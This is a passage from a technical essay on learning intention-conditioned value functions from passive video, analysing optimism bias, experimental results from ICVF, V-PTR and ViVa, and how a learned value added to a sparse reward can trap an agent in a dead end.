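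With only video, the program can't try different actions, so it learns mostly from the recorded steps that served z. Before training, the researchers choose Z and the program initialises φ, ψ and T. It then repeats the following steps until the estimates settle.

The program first draws two neighbouring frames s and s′ from a clip, along with an outcome s₊ and a goal frame for z. *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (Bhateja, Guo et al., 2023), which applied the method to Ego4D, describes how this sampling works. The outcome is the next frame, a later frame of the same clip, or a random frame from a different video. The program picks the goal in a similar way, and with some probability it uses the same frame for both. Nearby outcomes are important because 1(s = s₊) is almost always 0 for frames drawn at random. Using the same frame for both matters because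 the next calculation relies on V(s, z, z), the value of reaching z when acting on z, and the program would hardly ever train those values if it always drew the two frames independently.

Next, the program computes the advantage of the recorded step for the chosen intention:

A = r_z(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

A is positive when the step went better for someone with this intention than the program's current estimate for s. For someone who wants the drawer open, a step towards the handle should give a positive A. Early in training, the networks' values are arbitrary, so the sign of A is too. The sign becomes informative only as temporal-difference learning propagates value back from the goals.

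Finally, the program adjusts the three networks to reduce the loss

|α − 1(A < 0)| × ( V(s, s₊, z) − 1(s = s₊) − γV_target(s′, s₊, z) )²

The squared part is ordinary temporal-difference learning, with a visit to s₊ in place of a reward. V_target is a copy of the value function that lags behind the one in training, moving 0.5% of the way towards it at each update. The lag makes it less likely that errors will feed on themselves. The factor in front is the weight. Ghosh and colleagues set α = 0.9 for every task, so the weight is 0.9 for a step that served z and |0.9 − 1| = 0.1 for one that didn't. (Bhateja and colleagues print the loss without the absolute value. Read literally, that would give unhelpful steps a weight of −0.1 and drive the estimates away from their targets, so it is presumably a slip.)

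The weight depends on the advantage for z, even though the squared part concerns s₊. If z is the intention to open the drawer and s₊ is the mug on the floor, the program estimates how often the mug falls when the person is trying to open the drawer. If the program instead gave more weight to steps that brought s₊ closer, it would learn mostly from the clumsiest steps in the footage and estimate the value for a person who was trying to break the mug.

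Only the sign of A affects the weight, so a small error in the values can change the weight from 0.9 to 0.1. This change is most likely far from the goal, where the values are nearly flat. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analyses an agent on a line that compares the estimated values of the positions to its left and right. With errors of about 10% of the true value, the paper's formula gives an 8% chance of choosing the wrong direction when the goal is 10 steps away, and 39% when it is 50 steps away.

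A distant goal is a poor guide to the next step, even when the value estimates are perfect. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) give the example, in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, of a robot that has to put three objects in their places. It can place them in up to six orders, and the final frame looks the same after each, so that frame doesn't show which object to move first. They prove that, for data from a behaviour that depends only on the current state, a more distant future state never contains more information about the present action than a nearer one.

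### Half the recordings go left

The weighting rule comes from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), which uses expectiles to estimate the value of the best recorded action without trying unrecorded ones. The average of a set of samples is the number with the smallest total squared distance to them. An expectile minimises the same total after multiplying the squared distances to samples above it by α and those to samples below it by 1 − α. At α = 0.5 it is the average, and as α increases it moves towards the largest sample.

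Suppose that in the three-state world, the people on film could choose to go from S to either L or R, and half the recorded steps go each way. What does the program learn about reaching L on purpose?

Every recorded step from L stays at L, so the estimate there settles at 10, the solution of V = 1 + 0.9V. Nobody reaches L from R, so the value at R is 0. A step from S to L therefore has a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a step from S to R has a target of 0. An agent that wants L would always go there from S, so the true value at S for that agent is 9.

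Plain averaging gives 4.5. This is the value for someone who wanders to L half the time, with no particular wish to be there.

With α = 0.9, call the estimate v. As long as v is between 0 and 9, a step to L has an advantage of 9 − v, which is positive, and a step to R has an advantage of −v, which is negative. The estimate stops moving when the two weighted pulls balance:

0.9 × (9 − v) = 0.1 × v

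The solution is v = 8.1. In general it is 9α, so α = 0.99 gives 8.91, and the estimate approaches 9 as α approaches 1. Kostrikov and colleagues prove more generally that the expectile of any bounded quantity approaches its largest possible value as α approaches 1.

The same weights apply to the other outcomes. For an agent that wants L, the program learns a value of 0.9 for ending up at R, instead of the true 0. With the one visit to S, the learned row is 1, 8.1, 0.9, which still adds up to 10. These are exactly the values for an agent that goes to L nine times out of ten, so training with α = 0.9 gives the values of an agent that mostly, but not always, acts on its intention. It also sets a lower limit on ε in Proposition 1, because the squared errors in this row add up to 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 however good the networks are. For the reward of 2 at L and −1 at R, the learned value is 15.3 and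 the true value is 18. The squared error of 7.29 is just within the bound of 1.62 × 5 = 8.1.

The estimate also depends on how often people in the footage did the useful thing. If a fraction p of the recorded steps from S go to L, it is

v = 9 × αp / ( αp + (1 − α)(1 − p) )

With α = 0.9, this falls back to 4.5 when one step in ten goes to L. When only one step in a hundred does, it is 0.75, although L is just as easy to reach as before. Deliberate behaviour therefore gets a low value just because it is rare.

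These shortfalls compound along a route. If the route to a goal passes ten junctions, and at each one half the people filmed turned off into a dead end, the learned value is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the true value. Plain averaging would give 0.1%. A higher α would reduce the shortfall but make the estimate depend heavily on the few highest targets, including any that are high by mistake.

### When chance looks like intent

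If a coin flip instead sends the agent from S to L or R regardless of its action, an agent trying to reach L gets there half the time, so the true value is 4.5.

The video is the same as before, with half the recorded steps from S going to L and half to R. The program therefore computes the same advantages and learns the same value of 8.1, which is now 80% too high. Raising α brought the estimate closer to the truth when people could choose, but it makes the estimate worse when a coin flip determines the step. Plain averaging, which was badly wrong before, now gives exactly the right value. No value of α works in both cases, and the frames contain no evidence of which case produced them.

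This is the optimism bias that Ghosh and colleagues concede. The program computes the advantage from a single next state, so it cannot distinguish a lucky step from a well-chosen one. Park and colleagues discuss the same problem in *HIQL*, which trains a function of the form V(s, g) on frames without actions, using the same kind of weight. They conclude that no method can learn unbiased values from state sequences alone unless the world is deterministic, and that theirs in effect treats all randomness as under the agent's control. For example, someone who rolls a die hoping for a six succeeds one time in six, but with p = 1/6 and α = 0.9, the formula above gives that person 64% of the value they would have if they could choose the number.

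The bias grows with the length of the route, as the shortfall did. If reaching a goal takes ten lucky coin flips in a row, the true chance is about one in a thousand, but the learned value corresponds to a 35% chance, more than 350 times too high.

Ghosh and colleagues report that the bias was not a major nuisance in their experiments, but those experiments are a mild test. They used a simulated walking robot in mazes, a block-pushing task seen from above, and Atari games. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, list simulated locomotion and Atari among benchmarks with little or no randomness, and argue that such benchmarks hide the problem. They also point out that a world can behave randomly simply because the agent doesn't see all of it, as with a drawer that may or may not be locked. Household video must contain many such cases.

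Ghosh and colleagues also exempt exogenous noise, which is randomness that the agent's behaviour doesn't influence, such as the weather. The exemption is sound as long as the noise makes no difference to the goal, but the goals here are whole frames, which noise can affect. If the goal frame shows a sunlit kitchen and the sun comes out during a step, the scene gets closer to that frame. An exact calculation would then give the step a high weight, even though the cook didn't cause the change.

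### Corrections that need the actions

Kostrikov and colleagues anticipated the problem of lucky samples and solved it for data with actions. Their method learns two functions. Q(s, a) takes a plain average over the next states that followed action a, which removes the effect of luck. V(s) then takes the expectile over actions only. If a coin flip determines the move from S, every action has a Q-value of 4.5, so the expectile is 4.5 for any α. If the agent can choose, going left has a Q-value of 9 and going right has 0, and with α = 0.9 the expectile is 8.1 as before. Action labels are therefore enough to distinguish the two cases. Video has no action labels, so the ICVF loss drops Q and loses this protection against luck.

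For worlds with randomness, Ghosh and colleagues refer to more complicated techniques that can correct the estimate. One of these is by Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, who study agents that imitate recordings which ended well. In their example, one action leads to a reward of 100 but only with a probability of 1%, while another reliably earns 10. An agent that imitates the best recording picks the long shot, which is worth 1 on average. Yang and colleagues describe the future of each recording with a latent variable z and impose a constraint on it:

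MI( sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ ) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Under the constraint, z can contain information about which actions the agent will take, but it can't contain any further information about what happens next once the action is known, so it can't encode luck. A matching constraint applies to the rewards.

The other technique comes from *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which uses simulated driving. A planner that relies on a single model of the car and the traffic together tends to choose plans that work only if the other drivers cooperate. Villaflor and colleagues instead train one model of the driver's own behaviour and another of how the surroundings respond, then look for a plan that does well even under the worst response the second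 model predicts. This caution may suit driving better than tasks such as opening kitchen drawers.

Paster and colleagues, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite for the bias, also propose a remedy. In their gambling game, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two are gambles. Among the recordings that ended with a reward of 1, a third contain a gamble that loses 2.5 on average, so an agent that imitates these recordings averages −0.17 per game, however many recordings it has. Their method groups the recordings into clusters and adjusts the clusters until a recording's cluster no longer helps to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each recording is then scored by the average return of its cluster, so a lucky win counts no more than an unlucky loss from the same gamble. In their experiments, this raised the agent's average reward from about 0 to 1.0, the best possible,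 in the gambling game, and from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random.

All of these corrections need recorded actions, which passive data lacks by definition. Leaving the actions out doesn't work either, because without aₜ the constraint in *Dichotomy of Control* would prevent z from containing any information about the next state. In the three-state world, z could then not distinguish going to L from going to R, and it would be useless as an intention. The techniques Ghosh and colleagues cite can therefore correct the bias in reinforcement learning in general, but not on the passive data their method is for.

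An agent can resolve the ambiguity by acting. If it tries one action at S ten times and reaches L every time, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a fair coin lands the same chosen way ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. *HIQL* takes its actions from a separate labelled dataset, which it uses only to train the policy, so the values keep their bias. Labels aren't always enough either, because people may never have tried the action that matters. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a proof using two worlds in which every recording shows the same action earning ½. An action that nobody took would earn 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Any learner that only watches must behave identically in both, so in at least one of them it earns at least ¼ less on average than the best choice would. Trying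 the untested action once would show which world it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues train a reinforcement learner on top of φ. If its data shows that no action at S makes a difference, the learner can replace an overestimate of 8.1 with 4.5, because φ only has to distinguish the states, not assign them the right values. A system such as ViVa uses the video-trained value directly as part of the reward, so any overestimate that comes from treating luck in the footage as skill becomes part of what the robot is trained to maximise.

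## What the learned features did in mazes, games and on a real robot arm

Ghosh and colleagues tested the ICVF's features φ by passing them to an ordinary offline learner with a small labelled dataset. If the features are good, the learner should do better than one that starts from random features.

When the team froze φ during the later training, the learner's value estimates often diverged, so they let φ change. They kept the ICVF loss on the original recordings as a penalty to hold φ close to its starting point.

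### Four datasets from two mazes

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to the top-right corner of a maze. The learner receives the robot's state as 29 numbers, including its position and joint angles, not as images. Ghosh and colleagues took two public datasets from a medium-sized maze and two from a large one and deleted the actions and rewards, leaving a million frames of passive data in each. The later learner got 250,000 labelled steps, or roughly 250 walks. For comparison, an "oracle" learner got the actions and rewards for all million frames.

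The table shows the share of attempts that reached the corner, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. "Diverse" and "play" are the two datasets for each maze.

| Pre-training | Medium, diverse | Medium, play | Large, diverse | Large, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Matching states with later states | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| RLV | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
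| ICVF | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Oracle | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Averaged over the four columns, ICVF features raised success from 0.34 to 0.52, while full labels raised it to 0.58. The features thus gave about three-quarters of the improvement that full labels did. More data alone wasn't enough, because pre-training that matched each state with later states from the same walk gave the same average as no pre-training.

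Ghosh and colleagues write that their method, ICVF, had the highest final performance in all four settings, but their table contradicts this. RLV matches ICVF on both "play" datasets and is marginally ahead on the large "diverse" one. ICVF has a clear lead only on the medium "diverse" dataset, where RLV's results varied a lot between runs (±0.25).

*Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced RLV, which adds the missing actions and rewards to unlabelled recordings so that a standard reinforcement learner can train on them together with the agent's own experience. RLV trains an inverse model on the labelled data to predict the action that led from one frame to the next, then uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for every step of the unlabelled recordings. The last frame of each recording gets a large reward and every other frame a small one.

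Ghosh and colleagues point out that the mazes are the ideal case for RLV, because the labelled and unlabelled walks come from the same robot in the same maze. The pseudo-labels should therefore be nearly right, which makes RLV's good scores unsurprising. The ICVF features are more impressive because they kept up without using any action labels during pre-training.

### Position matters more than posture

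To see what φ retained, Ghosh and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the robot's state from it. The relative error was 2% for the position in the maze, 15% for the joint angles and 40% for the joint velocities. The objective should produce this pattern, since on a long walk the robot's future depends much more on which corridor it is in than on how far one knee is bent.

They also fitted simple value functions on top of the frozen features for ten random goals and compared them with the true values. The learned value rose in the right direction 74% of the time with ICVF features, compared with 70% for VIP and 63–64% for two other methods. The errors differed less in size, averaging 11.9 for ICVF and 12.9 to 13.8 for the others, with a spread of about 1. Direction matters more for choosing a route, since the agent only has to pick the better neighbouring state.

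To test whether intentions are needed, the team ran an ablation that replaced the many goals with a single intention, which was whatever the recorded robots happened to be doing. Success fell in the large maze but not in the medium one. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that long-range structure is harder to capture without intentions. This explanation fits with how quickly plain averaging shrinks the value of a goal many junctions away. In the medium maze, however, the whole benefit seems to come from predicting future states rather than from modelling what anyone was trying to reach.

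Another ablation replaced the product φ(s)ᵀT(z)ψ(s₊) with an unrestricted network that combined the state features with the outcome and the intention. This network approximated the ICVF better, but its features were worse for the later learner. An unrestricted network can leave useful information in φ in a form that its later layers have to decode, and the new learner doesn't receive those layers. Prediction accuracy during pre-training is therefore a poor guide to how useful a model's features will be.

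### Videos of other bodies

XMagical is a simulated tabletop seen from above, where an agent has to move three blocks into a pink zone and earns part of the reward for each block. The agent's body is a gripper or a short, medium or long stick. Ghosh and colleagues first trained the program on video, using either 150,000 frames of grippers or 450,000 frames of only the three sticks. They then trained the gripper on just 10,000 labelled steps.

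With gripper video, VIP and the method that matches frames with later frames also learned useful features. With stick video, only the ICVF features led to good performance. Some of the competing features occasionally did not capture the agent's position. RLV did reasonably well with gripper video but failed completely with stick video.

RLV fails because it assumes that every state and action of the filmed agent has a counterpart for the robot, and vice versa, with the same consequences. Schmeckpeper and colleagues call this assumption a simplification. Suppose the filmed agent uses a long stick to sweep two blocks along in one stroke. The gripper may have no action with that effect, but the inverse model must still output a gripper action. The Q-function then trains on a false record in which that action moved two blocks. With enough such records, the learner associates the wrong consequences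 with the actions it has to choose between.

An ICVF avoids this error because it doesn't predict actions. From stick video, it learns that blocks at the edge of the zone will soon be inside it if the agent is trying to move them there, which is also true for a gripper. The later learner works out the gripper's actions from the gripper's own data.

Despite this result, pseudo-labels may still work across different bodies in other settings. Schmeckpeper and colleagues reported that a simulated robot could learn from real videos of people. Their robot kept practising online, and they expected its own experience to counteract errors in the labels. The gripper in XMagical learned offline from 10,000 steps, so it couldn't gather new experience to counteract such errors.

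The embodiment gap was also narrow, because only the agent's shape and movements changed while the camera, blocks, zone and task stayed the same. Video of a person's kitchen from a forehead-mounted camera differs from a robot's view in all of these respects.

### Ninety minutes of YouTube

For the Atari experiment, Ghosh and colleagues collected 37 YouTube videos of Pong, Breakout, Seaquest and Q*bert, with about 90 minutes for each game. This footage was messier, with varying colours and viewing angles. Some videos had text overlays or channel logos, and one was filmed with a phone pointed at a screen. The later learner trained on 100,000 frames from the simulator, including actions and rewards.

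ICVF features gave the best final performance in three of the four games, by large margins over the runner-up, a method that predicts the next state. They were also better for predicting the actions of a much stronger agent that had trained on 100 times as much data. When plotted, the learned values were uneven from one frame to the next but correct over long stretches of play. A reward used directly at each step needs to be accurate from frame to frame, so this is a practical reason to transfer the features rather than the values.

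The videos had no labels, but the team still picked them by hand, left out those with major modifications or glitches, and set a crop window, start and end frames, and a frame rate for each one. The agent also played the same game shown in the videos, so the experiment doesn't test whether the features carry over to a new game.

Lekkala, Bao and colleagues (2023) tried that harder case in *Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations*. They trained an encoder on Demon Attack and Space Invaders, then used it for other shooting games. They trained it to place two frames close together if the discounted reward that followed was similar, even if the games looked different. Agents with this encoder earned up to twice the reward of agents with earlier encoders, including VIP's. But the recordings included the games' rewards, so the data wasn't passive, and all the games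 shared the aim of shooting enemies. That shared aim may matter, because according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reward-specific pre-training helps in similar domains and does poorly in different ones.

### V-PTR: human video, robot data, then the task

Bhateja and colleagues used the ICVF on a real robot arm. Their system, V-PTR (Video Pre-Training for Robots), trains in three phases.

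The video phase trained an ICVF on the same selection of Ego4D clips used to train VIP and R3M, and produced an image encoder. Because neighbouring frames of a clip are so alike, a network can rely on accidental similarities between them, so the team randomly cropped the frames and shifted their colours.

In the robot phase, this encoder becomes the first part of a Q-function and of a policy. Both train on 150,000 transitions from Bridge, a collection of demonstrations by the same model of arm in toy kitchens. The recordings include the arm's actions, a label for the task, and a reward of 1 on each demonstration's last three steps. Training uses conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data. In this phase, the program learns what the arm's commands do, and the encoder adapts from a camera on a person's head to one behind the robot's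 shoulder. The training data includes neither the kitchen nor the tasks of the final test.

The task phase adds demonstrations of the target task, which a person recorded by steering the arm with a virtual-reality headset. The last three steps of each demonstration again receive a reward. Only a tenth of each training batch comes from these demonstrations and the rest comes from Bridge, so that the networks don't overfit to the few examples.

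The main results most likely used 44 demonstrations per task. The main text says 10, but the appendix says 44 and describes a separate experiment with 10, which had lower scores.

The main test had four tasks: taking a croissant out of a bowl, and putting a sweet potato on a plate, a knife in a pot and a cucumber in a pot. Each method got 12 trials per task, from four starting positions of the gripper. A trial lasted at most a minute, and tipping the croissant out of the bowl didn't count. The numbers of successes were:

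| Method | Main test, of 48 | Unfamiliar distractors nearby, of 48 | Unfamiliar target objects, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-PTR, all phases | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| Without the video phase | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the robot phase | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| VIP encoder, then offline learning | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Masked-image encoder, then imitation | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| R3M encoder, then imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows that the method needed both the video and the robot data. It had 24 successes with both phases, but only 5 to 7 when either was left out. The 7 successes without the robot phase are the most direct evidence here on the embodiment gap, because they show that features from human video and a few dozen demonstrations were not enough to control the arm reliably. The features became useful once 150,000 steps of robot experience had connected them to the arm's camera and commands.

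Bhateja and colleagues report that the robots trained with competing methods moved towards the relevant object but misjudged its position or closed the gripper too early. With V-PTR, the arm sometimes turned the gripper to fit the object before grasping and tried again after a failed grasp. The team also mapped which parts of the image influenced the policy most. For V-PTR these were the gripper and the object, while for VIP and the version without video the background had more influence.

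In the comparison with VIP, some of the gap between 24 and 2 may come from normalisation and not from how the two encoders learned from video. VIP's network uses batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and makes temporal-difference learning unstable. The team used another kind of normalisation in V-PTR, but for VIP's ready-made encoder they had to freeze the batch normalisation statistics. The comparisons with R3M and the masked-image encoder (which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures) also involve a difference in later training, because with those encoders the robot imitated demonstrations instead of learning values.

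RLV is missing from the table. Bhateja and colleagues argue that pseudo-labels work only if a frame of the video could be mistaken for a frame of robot data, which isn't possible when the video shows human hands in first person and the robot data shows an arm from over the shoulder. They knew of no successful attempt in such a setting. Their argument is good given the XMagical results, though they did not run the experiment.

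### What 48 trials can settle

If V-PTR and the version without video were equally good, a gap as large as 24 successes against 5 would turn up less than once in ten thousand experiments, so the totals are strong evidence of a real difference between the two. V-PTR's true success rate is much less certain, because 24 successes out of 48 is compatible with any rate from about 35% to 65%.

Counts for single tasks are weak evidence. V-PTR put the sweet potato on the plate in 6 of 12 trials, against 1 of 12 without video, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. On two harder tasks, V-PTR opened a microwave in 5 of 12 trials against 2 for VIP's encoder, and swept beans in 6 against 5, but these differences are too small to show which encoder is better.

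Bhateja and colleagues write that V-PTR succeeds half the time with new objects, but their table shows 3 successes in 9 trials, the same as VIP and V-PTR without its robot phase. That result fits any true success rate between roughly 7% and 70%, so the experiment gives almost no information about how well these methods handle new objects.

They also write that distractors made every method worse and that V-PTR suffered least. But in the table, VIP's successes rose from 2 to 4, presumably by luck, and V-PTR and the masked-image encoder each lost a sixth of their successes (4 of 24 and 1 of 6). The distractor test does add a second set of 48 trials, in which V-PTR had 20 successes and the version without video had 1.

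These calculations treat the trials as independent, but a trained network's quirks affect every trial that uses it. Repeating the training could change the result by more than repeating the trials, and the tables contain no figures for variation between training runs. The experiment with ten demonstrations helps because it involved fresh training. V-PTR succeeded in 15 of 48 trials on the same four tasks, VIP's encoder in 1 and the version without video in none. On beans, though, the version without video succeeded in 5 of 12 trials and V-PTR in 2.

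How much the video helps also depends on how the robot is told its task. In the main test, each task was identified by an arbitrary number. When the team replaced the numbers with encoded sentences, the version without video rose from 5 to 17 successes on the four tasks, while V-PTR rose only from 24 to 27. Across all six tasks, V-PTR still led, with 44 successes out of 72 against 21. A plausible explanation is that sentences, unlike numbers, relate a new task to similar ones in the robot data, and that video had partly made up for the lack of this information.

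None of the robot comparisons removed only the intentions. The results therefore show that this kind of video training helped, but not whether a single intention would have worked as well, as it did in the medium maze. Every method, including V-PTR, also remained sensitive to the height of the work surface, the camera angle and the robot's configuration.

### Retests in 2026

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) ran the most direct retest of the ICVF in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* They reimplemented it along with six other methods and measured how well each agent performed a task as soon as it received a reward function, without further training of its networks. ICVF had the best score for a simulated two-legged walker, 619 against 400 for the next method. It reached less than half the best score for a running cheetah (187 against 378) and for moving a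 cube with a robot arm (13 against 30).

ICVF again came first in a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, with 29% success against 19% for the runner-up, although the optimism bias ought to hurt it there. In the ordinary large maze it reached 23%, against 34% for the best method. No method won everywhere, and it is hard to find any other pattern in these results. The data included actions, and Zheng and colleagues give no ICVF result for the two image-based domains, so the retest covers the idea but not its use on video.

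They also prove a limit for the closely related forward-backward representations. If there are fewer features than combinations of state and action, as is always the case with camera images, then for some reward functions the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large. So no such set of features works well for every reward, and the practical question is which rewards a given set works well for.

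*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why passing on features can succeed where passing on values fails. In its experiments, a robot with a pre-trained policy practised online on six simulated manipulation tasks. Starting with a pre-trained Q-function gave little or no advantage over starting with a randomly initialised one, and on several tasks it was worse. The pre-trained Q-function estimates how well the *old* policy will do after each action, so its estimates go out of date as practice improves the policy. Even when the old policy succeeded almost every time, its Q-function ranked actions differently from the Q-function that practice eventually produced.

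Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore transferred only the image encoder and the first layer of the Q-function. They tested several kinds of encoder on 18 simulated tasks. Three were common kinds: one trained by imitation, one trained on the order of frames as in R3M, and DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder trained on 142 million pictures. With EXPO, which reuses old experience to train a Q-function, these three did no better on average than an encoder with random weights. With PPO, which trains only on fresh experience, all three helped on the three tasks where the team tried them. So whether visual pre-training helps depends on the learner, and it is risky to generalise from V-PTR's results, which came from one offline method.

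Value training on its own gave mixed results. With EXPO, it raised average success from 79.1% to 83.7% on 15 of the tasks, but success barely changed on the other three (89.7% against 90.6%). Hung and colleagues traced the weakness to the robot's own joint or gripper readings, which the network received along with the image. In a successful demonstration, these readings alone reveal how far the task has progressed, so the network could estimate progress without the image. To measure this effect, they replaced either the readings or the image with those from another moment and checked how far the Q-value moved towards that moment's value. In a standard method, swapping the readings moved it 90% of the way and swapping the image only 9%, so training put little pressure on the encoder to extract useful information from the image.

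An ICVF trained on video can't take this shortcut because video has no joint readings, but V-PTR's networks can take it in the robot phase, when they receive the arm's position. The shortcut might be one reason robot data without video did so poorly in the main test, although nobody has checked.

As a remedy, Hung and colleagues propose an extra loss that makes the network rank the demonstrated actions above others. Because the right action depends on where the objects are, the network has to use the image. Success rose to 90.5% on the 15 tasks and 97.8% on the three. The conservative penalty in V-PTR's robot phase is similar to this loss but weaker, and in Hung and colleagues' ablation it brought the three-task average to 93%, compared with 91% for random weights. Both need recorded actions, so passive video can't provide the most effective ingredient in this study. The demonstrations also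 showed the target task, and the team trained a new encoder for each task.

In *Local Motion Matters*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) address the embodiment gap. They argue that earlier methods tie what they learn too closely to the shape of the whole body. A person playing tennis moves very differently from a walking robot, but the person's arm swinging upwards may resemble the robot's leg doing the same. Their program tracks points on the people in a video, cuts out the small patch of motion around each point, and learns from the patches. They pre-trained it on short clips of people handling objects and tested it on simulated walking robots and robot arms.

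When Wang and colleagues' method encoded the motion of the whole frame at once, it did no better than IPV, an earlier method that also works with whole images. With patches, it scored 681 on a running task, compared with 595 for IPV. The most informative experiment removed the part of each pre-trained model that predicts how a scene will change. Wang and colleagues' method lost 10% to 11% of its score, but IPV lost at most 1.5%. IPV had therefore learned almost nothing usable about motion from the human videos, and most of the benefit came from learning what things look like. The same could be true of V-PTR, which Wang and colleagues cite but did not run.

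*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more than the features. It trains a policy, a value model and a model that predicts the results of actions, all on human video. It then adapts the value and prediction models to the robot with data the robot collects by itself, because people on film rarely fail in the ways robots do. When the robot fails at a task, the system goes back to a moment in the failed attempt, proposes other actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses the value model to pick the best. The policy then trains on that choice. On seven real tasks with two different robots, average success rose from 40% for plain imitation to 81%.

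That is a much stronger result on hardware than V-PTR's, and it suggests that values learned from human video can be useful in themselves once adapted to a robot. However, the data isn't passive, because the human videos come with estimates of the wrist's position and how far the hand is closed, which serve as shared actions for people and robots. The value model also trains on a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a person still has to steer the robot through a small set of demonstrations for each task.

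## ViVa: adding a video-trained value to a sparse reward

V-PTR kept the image encoder from its video training and discarded the value estimates. ViVa, by Dashora and colleagues, keeps the estimates and adds them to the robot's reward. It is meant for online learning with a sparse reward, where the robot gets a signal only when it completes the task and otherwise has to stumble on success by chance. ViVa gives the robot feedback at every step:

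r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s, g)

Here r is the sparse task reward, g is the goal state, and V(s, g) is a negative number that estimates how far s is from g. V is the ICVF with the outcome set equal to the goal, so ViVa does not use the ICVF's ability to predict side effects such as a falling mug.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an unrelated system, also called ViVa, that turns a video generator into a value model and trains on robot episodes labelled as successes or failures.

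### From Ego4D to the robot

In the first stage, the ICVF trains on Ego4D for a million steps, which took a day and a half on one specialised chip. The goal for each training example is a later frame of the same clip 80% of the time, a random frame 10% of the time and the current frame the remaining 10%.

The second stage continues the same training on recordings from the robot's own environment. These recordings don't have to show the task, and the value function doesn't use their actions.

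The team then freezes the value function, and the robot practises online. Half of each training batch comes from the robot's new experience and half from the environment recordings, this time including their actions. This part of the system is RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), which *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposed as a way to use old recordings without pre-training. RLPD also normalises the signals inside the Q-network, which stops its estimates for unrecorded actions from growing without limit. ViVa is essentially RLPD plus the value term, so RLPD is the most informative method to compare it with.

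ViVa requires more human input than the formula shows. Someone has to specify the goal g, build a detector that gives the reward r on success, and collect action-labelled recordings in the target environment. The team also compared saved versions of the value function to find strong ones before starting the online runs.

ViVa drops the factorised form φ(s)ᵀT(z)ψ(s₊). When Dashora and colleagues tried it in a maze, training collapsed early and the values were noisy. They replaced it with a network that encodes the current frame, outcome and goal, joins the three codes, and computes the value from them with no further restriction. This network's values changed more smoothly along a path. Ghosh and colleagues got poorer features from such a network, but that doesn't matter here because ViVa uses only the values.

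### A penalty at every step

ViVa trains its ICVF with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, so the correct value k steps from the goal is −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The loss printed in the paper leaves out the −1, but the list of settings includes it. With γ = 0.99, this value is −9.56 at 10 steps and −39.5 at 50 steps, and it never falls below −100.

The agent receives this penalty at every step. On a direct walk from 10 steps away, the discounted total is −51.8, compared with a task reward of 1. At this scale, the learned value influences the robot's behaviour far more than the reward that defines the task.

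That does no harm if the values are exact and the world is deterministic. An agent that starts k steps from the goal is at least k − t steps away after t steps, and on the direct route it is always exactly that far away. No other route has a smaller penalty at any step, so the direct route is still the best, though it may not be when some values are wrong.

### A dead end that looks like the goal

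Suppose a dead end lies 10 steps from the goal, and the value function gives it −0.2 instead of −9.56. All other values are correct, γ is 0.99, and reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. An agent that stays in the dead end forever gets a total of

−0.2 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.2/0.01 = −20

If the agent walks to the goal instead, it gets −0.2 for the first step and then the correct penalty at each step from 9 steps away down to 1. After discounting, these penalties add up to −42.4, and the goal reward of 0.91 brings the total to about −41.5. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore stays in the dead end. With the correct value, staying would total −956, and the agent would leave at once.

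This takes a large error. A dead end 10 steps from the goal is a trap only if its value is above about −0.42, which is higher than the −1 that a state right next to the goal should have. When the goal is further away, a lower value is enough, because the agent collects many large penalties on a long walk. At 50 steps, any value above about −8.9 makes the dead end a trap, so it only has to look about nine steps from the goal.

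In their maze experiment, Dashora and colleagues shrank the penalty by multiplying V by 0.001. The total reward would then be −0.02 for staying in the first dead end and about 0.87 for walking, so the agent would leave. Shrinking the penalty helps less when the goal is far away, because discounting shrinks the goal reward too. With the maze settings, an agent 500 steps from the goal still gets a penalty of 0.39 per step, while the goal reward is worth only 0.007.

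### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Extra rewards caused this kind of failure long before anyone learned them from video. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal but didn't penalise it for heading away, so it learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

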